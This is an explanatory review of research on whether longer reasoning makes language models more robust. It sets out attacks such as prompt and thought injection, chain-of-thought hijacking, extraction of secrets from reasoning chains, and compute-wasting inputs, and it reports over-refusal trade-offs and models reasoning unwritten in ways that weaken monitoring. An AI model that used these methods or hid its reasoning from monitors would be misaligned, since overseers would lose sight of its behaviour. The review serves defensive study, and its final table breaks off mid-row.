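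The comparison with unaltered pictures is more convincing. All three models without adversarial training gained about five or six points less from extra reasoning on altered pictures than on unaltered ones, while FARE and Delta2 gained about the same on both. The two large models were among those that gained less on altered pictures, so size alone does not preserve the benefit of reasoning.

Delta2's result also suggests a simpler explanation than the hypothesis. Its direct answers were 62.0 per cent accurate on both altered and unaltered pictures, so these attacks hardly affected it. Chain-of-thought seems to have improved its recognition as usual, and may not have made it more resistant to the attack, because earlier training had already made it resistant.

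### A reasoning model with a retrained encoder

The closest match to the o1 experiments used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open reasoning model that accepts images. McDonald and colleagues set the length of its reasoning with budget forcing and averaged 30 runs on the Attack-Bard pictures. Adding thousands of reasoning tokens barely improved the original model's accuracy on altered pictures, but it helped significantly after the team adversarially trained the model's vision encoder.

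One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. Over 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the snout came up 28 times in the retrained model's output. It came up four times in the output of the original model, which concluded that the picture showed no snout and gave the wrong answer.

This is better evidence than the LLaVA comparison, because the two models differ mainly in the training of one component. But results from other versions, which the team trained at different values of ε, fit the hypothesis less well. Versions trained at ε = 4/255 started out more accurate on altered pictures and somewhat less accurate on unaltered ones, but gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible improvement. If so, extra robustness makes longer reasoning more useful only up to a point.

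Such results can fit the hypothesis partly because its central quantity, how closely the altered pictures resemble the training data, is loosely defined. The team inferred this resemblance from the amount of adversarial training and the size of ε rather than measuring it directly, and both factors also affect how accurately a model interprets pictures. A stronger test would score each model's descriptions of the altered pictures, then check whether those scores predict the benefit of reasoning better than the model's training history does.

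### Newer models

In tests on newer models, more reasoning effort has given little protection. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered pictures so that models would describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. They built the attack on three freely available image models and transferred it to ten commercial ones, where it succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time on average. They also tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and more effort did not consistently lower the success rate. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time without reasoning and 70 per cent at high effort.

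The same kind of attack can get past content moderation. In another of their tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to detect unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. The alterations cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent and Opus 4.8's from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found much the same on GPT-5. One older attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 96 per cent at medium and high. Their own attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against o3, an OpenAI model that can reason about images. In some cases, o3 noticed suspicious marks in the picture but still described the scene the attacker wanted. Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning in text does not directly change the vision encoder's output.

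Some models are much easier to fool than others. At ε = 16/255, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5 but 60 per cent against GPT-6 Astra. At 4/255, none of the attacks they tried succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time against the GPT-6 models they tested. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning effort should matter more at these small budgets, and varying it there would be a useful test.

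Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *RedPhys*, attacked 13 models on tasks such as driving and handling objects, and found that neither a model's size nor extra training in physical reasoning made it robust. But they ran every model with explicit reasoning switched off, so their results do not show how more reasoning effort would have affected robustness.

### Can reasoning help without retraining?

If a model needs adversarial training before longer reasoning can help it resist altered images, longer reasoning is a much less attractive defence, because developers still have to choose which alterations to train against. How much the reasoning helps then depends on the model's earlier training.

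The extra training can be modest. McDonald and colleagues' main InternVL result came from 4,500 rounds of training on 24 pictures each, or about 108,000 pictures in all, on a machine with four graphics processors. But such training can make models less accurate on unaltered pictures, where FARE and Delta2 scored about eight percentage points below LLaVA when the models answered directly. The team therefore suggests adversarial training mainly for security applications, and the version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* presented at the 2026 ICLR conference recommends combining it with inference-time defences.

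Some methods improve a model's input without changing its weights. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to each picture before an ordinary model processed it. Performance under attack rose from near zero to roughly the level of adversarially trained models. However, their attacker knew the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations, so an attack designed to counter them might do much better. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) reports that reasoning with visual steps made models more accurate but more sensitive to altered images. Adding a separate object-detection model reduced that sensitivity without retraining the original models.

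McDonald and colleagues tested only models that accept images, but their hypothesis may also explain some of the earlier text results. Most text attacks consist of ordinary words, which a model can read even when they are meant to mislead it. In the arithmetic tests, longer reasoning was least effective against soft tokens, which correspond to no real words.

Familiar input does not guarantee that extra reasoning will help, though. Yin and colleagues' trained injections were also written in ordinary language, so GPT-5.6-Terra could presumably read them well, yet more reasoning effort barely helped it resist them.

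## How the reasoning itself becomes a target

A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more room to apply its rules, but it also gives attackers a new target. The chain may contain a secret that the final answer leaves out, or a command that takes effect before the model has answered. Attackers can also try to cut the reasoning short, fill it with irrelevant work or feed the model text that looks like its own reasoning. Longer reasoning often helped in tests that checked only final answers, but such tests miss much of the risk to the reasoning itself.

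### Secrets in the reasoning chain

In its experiments, OpenAI assumed that attackers could not see the model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues dropped that assumption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' raw reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, and xAI's commercial Grok service also exposed its reasoning at the time.

Their argument starts from a simple bound. Suppose some tokens are forbidden, such as a secret passcode, and each new token has at least probability p of being forbidden, whatever the model has written so far.

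1. The probability that any one token is safe is then at most 1 − p.
2. A chain of L tokens leaks nothing only if all L tokens are safe, which has a probability of at most (1 − p)ᴸ.
3. The probability of at least one leak is therefore at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If p is 0.0001, the chance of a leak is at least about 1 per cent at the team's smallest budget of 100 tokens and about 80 per cent at its largest, 16,000.

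Wu and colleagues then repeated their three tests, but judged the reasoning chain instead of the final answer, failing a model if forbidden text appeared anywhere in the chain. On prompt injection, R1-Qwen-14B's pass rate fell from about 90 per cent at the smallest budget to under 20 per cent at the largest. Its pass rate on prompt extraction fell by roughly 60 per cent, and pass rates on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 per cent across the models. The team calls this an inverse scaling law, because more computation made the models less robust. The size of the drop is more informative than its direction, which is not very surprising, since a passcode that has appeared in a chain stays there whatever the model writes next.

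The risk of a leak also seems to vary along the chain. If R1-Qwen-14B had kept leaking at the rate of its first 100 tokens, only about one chain in 20 million would have stayed clean for 16,000 tokens. If the share that stayed clean was actually anywhere near 20 per cent, the average risk per token over the whole chain was about a tenth of the risk at the start. This may be because some prompts are riskier than others, so the chains likely to leak do so early.

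Another likely reason is that models tend to leak a protected item when they are considering it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models as personal assistants that held a fictional user's details and had to decide which ones to share. In a sample of 100 reasoning chains that leaked private details, about three-quarters of the leaks were the model stating the one item it was asked about. For example, a model asked for the user's age would begin by noting that the user is 34. A short chain can therefore leak too, and extra reasoning is most dangerous when the model returns to the private detail. Budget forcing may exaggerate the effect, because each "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider.

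How much it matters that the reasoning is exposed depends on what the attacker wants. In the injection test, a chain failed if it contained the answer to the injected question. When that question was what books are made of, the forbidden word was "paper", which a model might well write while deciding to ignore the question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers usually care only about the final output, so R1-Qwen-14B's sharp fall came on the type of attack where exposure matters least. But in prompt extraction, the attacker succeeds as soon as the passcode appears in a visible chain. Detailed instructions for a crime are also as useful in the reasoning as in the answer.

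Longer reasoning can make a model's answers more private while exposing more private information in the reasoning itself. When Green and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the models' answers became more private by 9.85 percentage points on average, while their reasoning became less private by 12.35 points. The answers improved partly because the models became more reluctant to share in general, and two of the three also withheld more of the details they should have given.

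Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, found a similar split in some newer open models. Each model ran a service such as a hospital's patient portal, held the records of three fictional people and was allowed to share only the logged-in user's own data. Qwen3 8B's answers leaked protected data 55 per cent of the time with thinking mode off and 42 per cent with it on, but the latter figure rose to 65 per cent when leaks in the reasoning were included. With thinking mode on, Apertus 8B leaked more even in its answers. Across the models tested, between 3 and 49 per cent of replies leaked data only in the reasoning, and an instruction not to repeat personal data there made no significant difference.

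### Hiding the chain

Hiding the reasoning is the obvious defence, but attackers can sometimes extract it anyway. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Both models did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Even this low rate matters if the reasoning contains a secret such as a passcode, because one leak is enough to expose it.

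Green and colleagues found extraction much easier on open models. In about a quarter of cases, a simple injected instruction extracted at least one private detail from the reasoning that a similar attack on the system prompt had not. Models also exposed their reasoning by accident, when they carried on reasoning in the final answer in 5.55 per cent of cases on average.

Even when the reasoning is completely hidden, the answer can reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether another person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75 per cent of the people who had one and 25 per cent of those who did not, and it usually answered "no" for the rest of the second group. The model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal made a diagnosis more likely. If half the people had a diagnosis, a refusal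 would raise the probability that a given person had one from 50 to 75 per cent.

Removing private details from the reasoning has drawbacks too. Green and colleagues replaced these details with placeholders before the models wrote their answers. The answers became about three percentage points more private, but the models became about eight points less likely to share details they should have shared.

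A safer approach is to keep the secret away from the model. If other software fetches only the logged-in user's record, the model's reasoning cannot reveal anyone else's record. This does not work for information the model needs for its task, and it does not stop the model from writing harmful instructions from its own knowledge.

### Commands that run during reasoning

Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, can use tools such as web search while they reason. An injected instruction can therefore cause harm before the model writes an answer, whether or not anyone can see the reasoning.

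Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models to write tool calls inside their reasoning in a special notation. In 750 test cases, the model read material containing an instruction to call a particular function. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every time with a budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87 per cent of the time with 8,000.

This evidence is preliminary. The models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, and a 100-token chain leaves little room to write a call, so the perfect score at the smallest budget probably overstates the robustness of short reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the test on commercial models with real tools.

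A defender can check each tool call before it runs, wherever it appears in the model's output. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) recommend auditing the calls as well as the final response, running the agent in a restricted environment and flagging actions that do not fit the task. For instance, an agent that opens a network connection while summarizing a document should raise an alarm. These checks work less well when the harmful action looks like part of the task, as it did in the injections that Yin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6-Terra.

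### Too little reasoning

If a model is safer when it reasons for longer, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack. Human testers found a prompt that discouraged reasoning, and the team added it to a many-shot attack with 64 examples. The prompt sharply reduced o1-mini's computation and made the attack more successful. It worked less well on o1-preview, though the team warns that other prompts might succeed there.

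A monitor can help detect this attack by flagging unusually short reasoning chains. It would need to know how much reasoning a task normally takes, because easy questions also produce short chains. It would also miss most other attacks. Zaremba and colleagues found that most of their other attacks hardly changed the length of the reasoning, while a few made it longer.

### Long chains that go nowhere

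At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks that led to the longest 5 per cent of reasoning chains also succeeded more often on average than those that led to chains of typical length. The researchers think the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. They call this "nerd sniping", a joking term for distracting someone with an irresistible problem.

This is compatible with their main result, that more reasoning made attacks fail. The main result compares different effort settings, while the nerd-sniping result compares different inputs at the same setting. Higher effort can help on most inputs even if the inputs that produce the longest chains remain the most dangerous. The table shows how this could happen with 1,000 invented attacks at each setting.

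| Effort setting | Successes in 950 ordinary chains | Successes in the 50 longest chains | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 (20%) | 20 (40%) | 21% |
| High | 38 (4%) | 15 (30%) | 5.3% |

In this example, higher effort cuts the overall attack success rate by three-quarters, even though the longest reasoning chains do worse at both effort settings. The average benefit therefore does not guarantee a benefit on any particular input.

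The finding also does not show whether long chains cause wrong answers. A confusing input might produce both, in which case stopping the chain early would not help. If the digression itself causes the error, a limit on length would help, and attackers could exploit the weakness by giving the model a distraction. Zaremba and colleagues did not build an attack for this purpose, but their automated attacker sometimes found such distractions. In either case, a monitor could flag unusually long chains, though it would also raise false alarms on hard questions.

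### Diluted and imitated reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a jailbreak that buries a harmful request under a long, harmless puzzle. In a pilot test without the puzzle, the model s1-32B complied with 27 per cent of 100 harmful requests when its reasoning was minimal, 51 per cent when its reasoning ran to its natural length and 80 per cent when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

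The full attack succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on four commercial models. The researchers attribute this to the harmful request becoming a small part of the text that the model attends to, which weakens its tendency to refuse. However, length probably does not fully explain the attack's success. Wu and colleagues found no such weakening in final answers when they lengthened the reasoning of 12 other models, and the hijacking attack worked about equally well on GPT-5-mini at minimal, low and high effort (72, 76 and 68 per cent). The hijacking team proposes a defence that keeps the model attending to the harmful part of a prompt however long it reasons, but only someone with access to the model's internals can implement it.

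Attackers can also write the reasoning themselves. In a thought injection, text in a document imitates the model's reasoning, so the model may treat the attacker's conclusions as its own. Illendula and colleagues found that such text made agents carry out a harmful task in up to 50 per cent of runs, while the same request in ordinary wording never worked. The imitations came from reasoning that models had produced when asked to do the same task, so they may have worked partly because they contained a ready-made plan.

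One defence is to remove the special markers that enclose a model's reasoning. In this test, this cut the attack's success rate on the more vulnerable of the two models from 42–50 per cent to 8–10 per cent. But in a separate test of attempts to extract customer data, the markers made no clear difference for one of three models. Illendula and colleagues therefore suggest training a classifier to recognize text that reads like the model's reasoning, though an attacker could presumably vary the style to avoid it.

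### Inputs that waste computation

An attacker may also try to make a model use far more computation while still answering correctly. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted laborious but irrelevant problems in web pages, code and other material that models consult. The models worked on these problems in their reasoning, then answered the user's question as usual.

The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. OpenAI's o1 normally used about 160 tokens on these questions but used 7,440 under attack, and it still got every answer right. The multiple is high mainly because the questions were easy. On murder mysteries, the attack raised o1's usage from 1,300 tokens to 7,710, a similar total but only a sixfold increase.

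Newer models did not resist the attack better. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Users may never notice it, because the reasoning is often hidden and the answer looks normal. The application's developer usually pays for the extra tokens, but the model's provider pays if it charges a flat subscription.

Such attacks can also slow the service for everyone else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that set off very long reasoning. They simulated a service in which 10 per cent of requests were malicious and no response could exceed 32,000 tokens. The malicious requests took 64.3 per cent of the computing time, about 16 times as much per request as ordinary ones, and the service handled roughly half as many ordinary requests as before.

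The simulation shows that a length limit caps the damage from each request but doesn't prevent the attack. A lower limit would save more computation, but it would also cut off honest users with hard problems and reduce the protection that longer reasoning gives against other attacks. An operator who raises the limit to resist prompt injections lets each wasteful request use more computation.

The inputs are hard to detect because they contain nothing forbidden. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open safety filters, and none flagged their attack. Liu and colleagues report that 98.4 per cent of their prompts passed a detector that checked both the input and the output.

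Rewriting or filtering the material before the model reads it worked better, but reduced accuracy. Kumar and colleagues used another model to remove irrelevant passages. This eliminated the extra reasoning caused by planted problems tailored to the surrounding text, but accuracy fell by roughly half. With generic planted problems, the extra reasoning remained and the model got no questions right. Paraphrasing the material cut the increase in reasoning to 1.5-fold or less, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

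Kumar and colleagues also propose monitoring the model's reasoning for work unrelated to the question, which the provider can do even if users cannot see the reasoning. They suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads anything an attacker could have altered. That would limit the harm from planted problems, but it would not protect a provider from the attack Liu and colleagues describe, in which the user writes a question that causes long reasoning.

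## Does the reasoning decide whether a model refuses?

The attacks on reasoning matter to a defender only if the reasoning is doing useful work. For harmful requests, the case that it does rests on four premises:

1. While it reasons, the model consults the rules it has learned.
2. Consulting them can change whether it refuses.
3. The changes go the right way, so the model refuses more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.
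4. This still holds when an attacker has written the request.

A model might recite its policy at length and then give the answer it would have given anyway, and nobody could tell from reading its chain of thought. Testing these premises therefore requires experiments, and the results support some of them much more strongly than others.

### Training a model to consult its rules

The best evidence that models consult their rules comes from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train its o-series models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames the failures of earlier models partly on their having to respond instantly, and partly on their having to infer the rules from labelled examples without ever seeing the text. The training has four stages:

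1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives a model safety-related prompts along with the relevant policy text, and collects the resulting reasoning chains and answers. A second model, which also sees the policy, filters out the poor ones.
3. It deletes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The model now has to produce reasoning about a policy that is no longer in front of it, so it learns both what the policy says and how to apply it.
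4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores answers against the policy and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for payment methods that the police could not trace. In its reasoning chain, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, works through the policy on illicit behaviour and then refuses.

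OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 was better both at resisting the StrongREJECT jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions from a test called XSTest.

That 2024 result was encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differed in their training data and in whether they had learned the text of a policy. A model that knows the policy might refuse more accurately even without writing a chain of thought. Zaremba and colleagues isolated this effect better by varying only the amount of reasoning, though their models had already had this training.

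### What a probe finds before the reasoning starts

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether reasoning changes a model's decision to refuse or answer. They used four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Their main test set had 2,500 harmful prompts, most written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts of kinds that models tend to refuse. Four classifiers labelled each final answer as a refusal or not.

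A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it processes, and uses it to choose the next token. The team fitted a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the hidden state at the first token of each reasoning chain. They tested the probe on prompts they had not used to fit it.

The main score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-refusal. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The probe got between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Its yes-or-no predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on non-refusals) of 76 to 88 per cent.

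A second probe, which was given only the first word of the reasoning chain and not the hidden state, did little or no better than guessing. The signal was also weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. So by the time a model begins to reason, it has already computed something closely related to its eventual answer.

But even if a model's decision can be predicted before it starts reasoning, the model may not have made it yet. The hidden state presumably encodes how harmful a prompt looks, which would predict refusal even if the reasoning then determined the decision.

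An early decision may also be correct, since, as Ri and colleagues grant, the right answer to some prompts is obvious at once. However, this does not justify the early decisions in this study, where the models made many mistakes that reasoning could have corrected. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 86.9 per cent of the harmful prompts.

### Cutting the chain short

Experimenters have to interfere with the reasoning to find out whether it has any effect. Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning chains for each prompt and cut each chain at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its length. They generated eight final answers from every cut. The continuation variance is the average of 4q(1 − q) over the chains, where q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals.

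This is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. For seven refusals and one compliant answer, it is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. Eight tosses of a fair coin would average 0.875 rather than 1, because they often split unevenly.

For all four models, the value was already below 0.2 at the 20 per cent cut and fell further at later cuts. A value of 0.2 would result if about 6 per cent of the answers from each cut differed from the rest. The team concludes that the reasoning mostly follows a direction set near its start, and that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth.

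The formula alone does not quite establish this. It compares only answers that start from the same cut, so its value would be zero at both cuts if a model always refused at 20 per cent of the chain and always complied at 60 per cent. If the models had to answer immediately after the cut, as they did in the team's separate test of reasoning budgets, a low value shows that the model answered consistently at that point, but further reasoning could still have changed the answer. A model can also do meaningful reasoning in the first fifth of a chain. In a 1,000-token chain, that is 200 tokens, which is enough to recall a rule and apply it.

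Another of their tests avoids both problems by comparing full reasoning with none. The team generated 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and labelled each set by what most of its answers did. The two labels matched for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, so reasoning changed the decision for only a minority of prompts.

The team also tested whether a switch between refusal and compliance within a chain affects the answer. Three commercial models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15 to 34 per cent of chains switched sides. For each switch, the team generated 100 answers from the chain as it stood before the switch and 100 from the chain as it stood after. Depending on the model, 71 to 92 per cent of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers.

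Qwen3-8B's chains, for example, contained an average of 1.2 switches, of which only about 0.1 mattered. About three-quarters of all switches came when at least 95 per cent of the answers already went one way. These counts are approximate because all three labelling models agreed on only 64 per cent of sentences. Of the switches that mattered, 87 to 98 per cent moved the answer in the direction the text implied, so written deliberation can steer these models, though it seldom does.

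### Refusing more and judging better

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 10 of 100 harmless ones, and a new setting changes these figures to 20 and 30. The model now answers 20 fewer harmful requests but refuses 20 more harmless ones. The developer could perhaps have got the same result by telling the model to refuse when in doubt. A defence is an improvement only if it lowers one rate without raising the other.

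By this standard, turning on reasoning improved none of the four models. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception on a more lenient measure. Making the models reason past the point where they would normally stop hardly changed their behaviour.

In the tests by Fu and colleagues and in *Safety Paradox*, attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded far less often at higher reasoning effort. The result above suggests that some of this drop may have come from the model refusing more readily, rather than from better judgement. Researchers cannot separate the two using attack success rates unless the same test includes harmless requests.

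Ri and colleagues also tried three defences that insert safety text into the reasoning without changing the weights. The simplest, SafePath, starts the reasoning with a one-sentence reminder to consider safety first. The table shows its effect. The last column is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes between the two.

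| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 7.1 → 18.3 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 8.2 → 20.2 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 14.2 → −3.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 28.6 → 28.7 points |

On every model, the reminder reduced harmful answers and increased false refusals. The team describes this as moving along the trade-off between the two. It reports that none of the nine defences it tried, including six that retrain the model, improved both rates on any of the four models. One of the six, STAR-1, cut GPT-OSS-20B's over-refusal rate from 44.9 to 14.8 per cent but raised its attack success rate from 26.5 to 71.7 per cent.

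The results look slightly better for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, because the reminder increased their refusals of harmful prompts more than their refusals of harmless ones. This doesn't prove that their judgement improved. A model that refuses almost nothing has a narrow gap between the two refusal rates however well it can tell the prompts apart, and any push towards caution will widen that gap. An operator who considers one harmful answer far worse than one lost customer might still accept the extra refusals of harmless prompts. Nobody should accept them from Phi-4-Reasoning, which ended up refusing harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

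The reminders do not seem to have made the models deliberate more, either. The team counted all the switches in the chains, and the switches that mattered, with and without the three inserted-text defences. The defended models had fewer in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model whose chain begins with a warning apparently tends to continue cautiously.

Ordinary users would see far fewer false refusals than these figures suggest, because the harmless prompts were chosen to provoke them. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, one of the harder sets, but only 7.9 per cent of those in XSTest. OpenAI's claim that o1 improved on both sides of the trade-off relies on XSTest, a fairly easy test of over-refusal.

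### When the request is hard to recognize

In most of these prompts, the model could see the whole request before it began to reason. But in the cipher example, it had to decode the message to learn what the user wanted. It also had to piece together Fu and colleagues' scattered requests, where higher effort helped the gpt-oss models. Reasoning plausibly has more influence on whether a model refuses when the model has to work out what the request is.

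Research on ordinary problems fits this idea. Ri and colleagues cite two studies in which the final answer to an easy question could often be read from the model's hidden states at the start of the chain. The effect was much weaker for hard questions. Running Ri and colleagues' probe on scattered or encoded requests would test the idea directly. If the idea is right, the probe should do worse on these requests, and cutting the chain early should change more answers.

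Prompt injection is also a different task from refusal. In Wu and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning helped with injections but not with openly harmful requests. This is roughly what we would expect if models decide most refusals early but need time to work out whose instructions to follow. Ri and colleagues tested only refusal, so their results provide little evidence about injection.

Their harmful prompts included many jailbreaks, but nobody tailored them to the four models. An adaptive attacker might do more damage, especially if the opening of the chain largely fixes the outcome, because the attacker would then need to influence only the opening. Earlier research found a similar weakness in models without reasoning chains. Refusal depended on the first few tokens of the reply, and attackers could get past it by manipulating those tokens.

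The end of the chain may be vulnerable too. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025), which Ri and colleagues cite, examined the hidden states of poorly aligned reasoning models. Many of these models identified harmful prompts, and their hidden states indicated a likely refusal through most of the chain, but that signal dropped sharply just before the answer. It is unclear whether more reasoning before the drop would help.

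It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest commercial models. Ri and colleagues list the moderate size of their models as a limitation. In five more open models, one with 32 billion parameters, they again found that refusals and non-refusals were easiest to tell apart at the beginning and end of the chain. But they did not repeat the tests of whether reasoning changed the outcome on those models. Outsiders cannot read a closed model's hidden states or cut its chain at a chosen point, so only its developers could run the full set of tests.

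### Safety or general ability?

Even where longer reasoning prevents harmful answers, it may be a mistake to count this as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) defines its title as the practice of misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. It analysed dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks are closely correlated with general capability and training compute. The same criticism may well apply to longer reasoning, since developers use it mainly to improve models at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

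Zaremba and colleagues concede that this critique could apply to their own work, and give two answers. First, robustness on jailbreak benchmarks had not simply risen with capability, since earlier models trained with more computation tended to be less robust. If longer reasoning makes a model more robust where more training did not, it seems to add something that general capability did not. Second, operators can adjust the amount of reasoning after training, so they can use more of it when the stakes are high.

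The comparison with earlier models is suggestive, but it does not show how a single model's behaviour changes as it reasons for longer. Greater general ability may well explain part of o1-v's gain on altered images, for example. A better test would measure one model's ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack at every level of reasoning, and check whether resistance improves by more than accuracy would predict.

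Being able to adjust the reasoning is useful in practice, but it does not answer the objection. An operator who wants fewer successful attacks today has little reason to care whether the gain counts as safety or capability. The distinction matters more for predicting whether the gain will last. Attackers can use capable models too, so if longer reasoning only makes a model more capable in general, it may help attackers as well as defenders.

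### Reasoning that others can inspect

A reasoning chain can be useful even if it does not improve the answer, because a person or another model can read it and catch misbehaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to a Chinese news account of the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to better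 pretraining, and finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give models more control over what they write. The trend may not be inevitable, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training made chains more informative to monitors and reasoning that affects the outcome more common.

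## Deployed models tested with thinking on and off

Anthropic lets customers turn "thinking", its name for a written reasoning chain, on or off in some Claude models. Anthropic can therefore test the same model against the same attacks with thinking on and off. Earlier comparisons often used two different models, which made their results much harder to interpret.

### Pairs of different models

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three open reasoning models with three non-reasoning models from the same families (DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama). It used 35 sets of attack prompts in seven categories. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51 per cent of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53 per cent against the others, but the results varied greatly by category.

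| Type of attack | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a working jailbreak | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial text added to the end of a prompt | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| General prompt injection | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web code | 33.1% | 4.4% |

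The overall advantage of three points depends on how many prompt sets each category contained. Role-play jailbreaks accounted for 17 of the 35 sets and the automated search for one. If all seven categories counted equally, the reasoning models would do slightly worse, at 45.1 per cent against 44.4.

The results also differed between model families. The automated search succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5 per cent against its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, but in the Llama pair it succeeded less often against the reasoning model (25.9 per cent) than against the other (48.1 per cent). These percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so each is probably based on only 27 outputs. The paired models also differed in ways other than reasoning. The Llama pair matched a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta with a 49-billion-parameter one from NVIDIA, and the Qwen pair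 matched a coding model with a reasoning model. Any of these differences could have changed how a model responded to attacks.

### One model, two settings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, avoids this problem. It reports how often prompt injections worked when models wrote code, operated a computer through its screen or used a web browser. For coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that had learned from attacking earlier models. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments.

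Some of the July figures were mislabelled. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 disclosed that Gray Swan's "without thinking" runs on Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think. A new default had switched thinking on whenever the tester left the setting blank. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's filters for injected instructions. An asterisk marks the mislabelled runs.

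| Test | Model | July, on | July, "off" | September, on | September, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | – | – |
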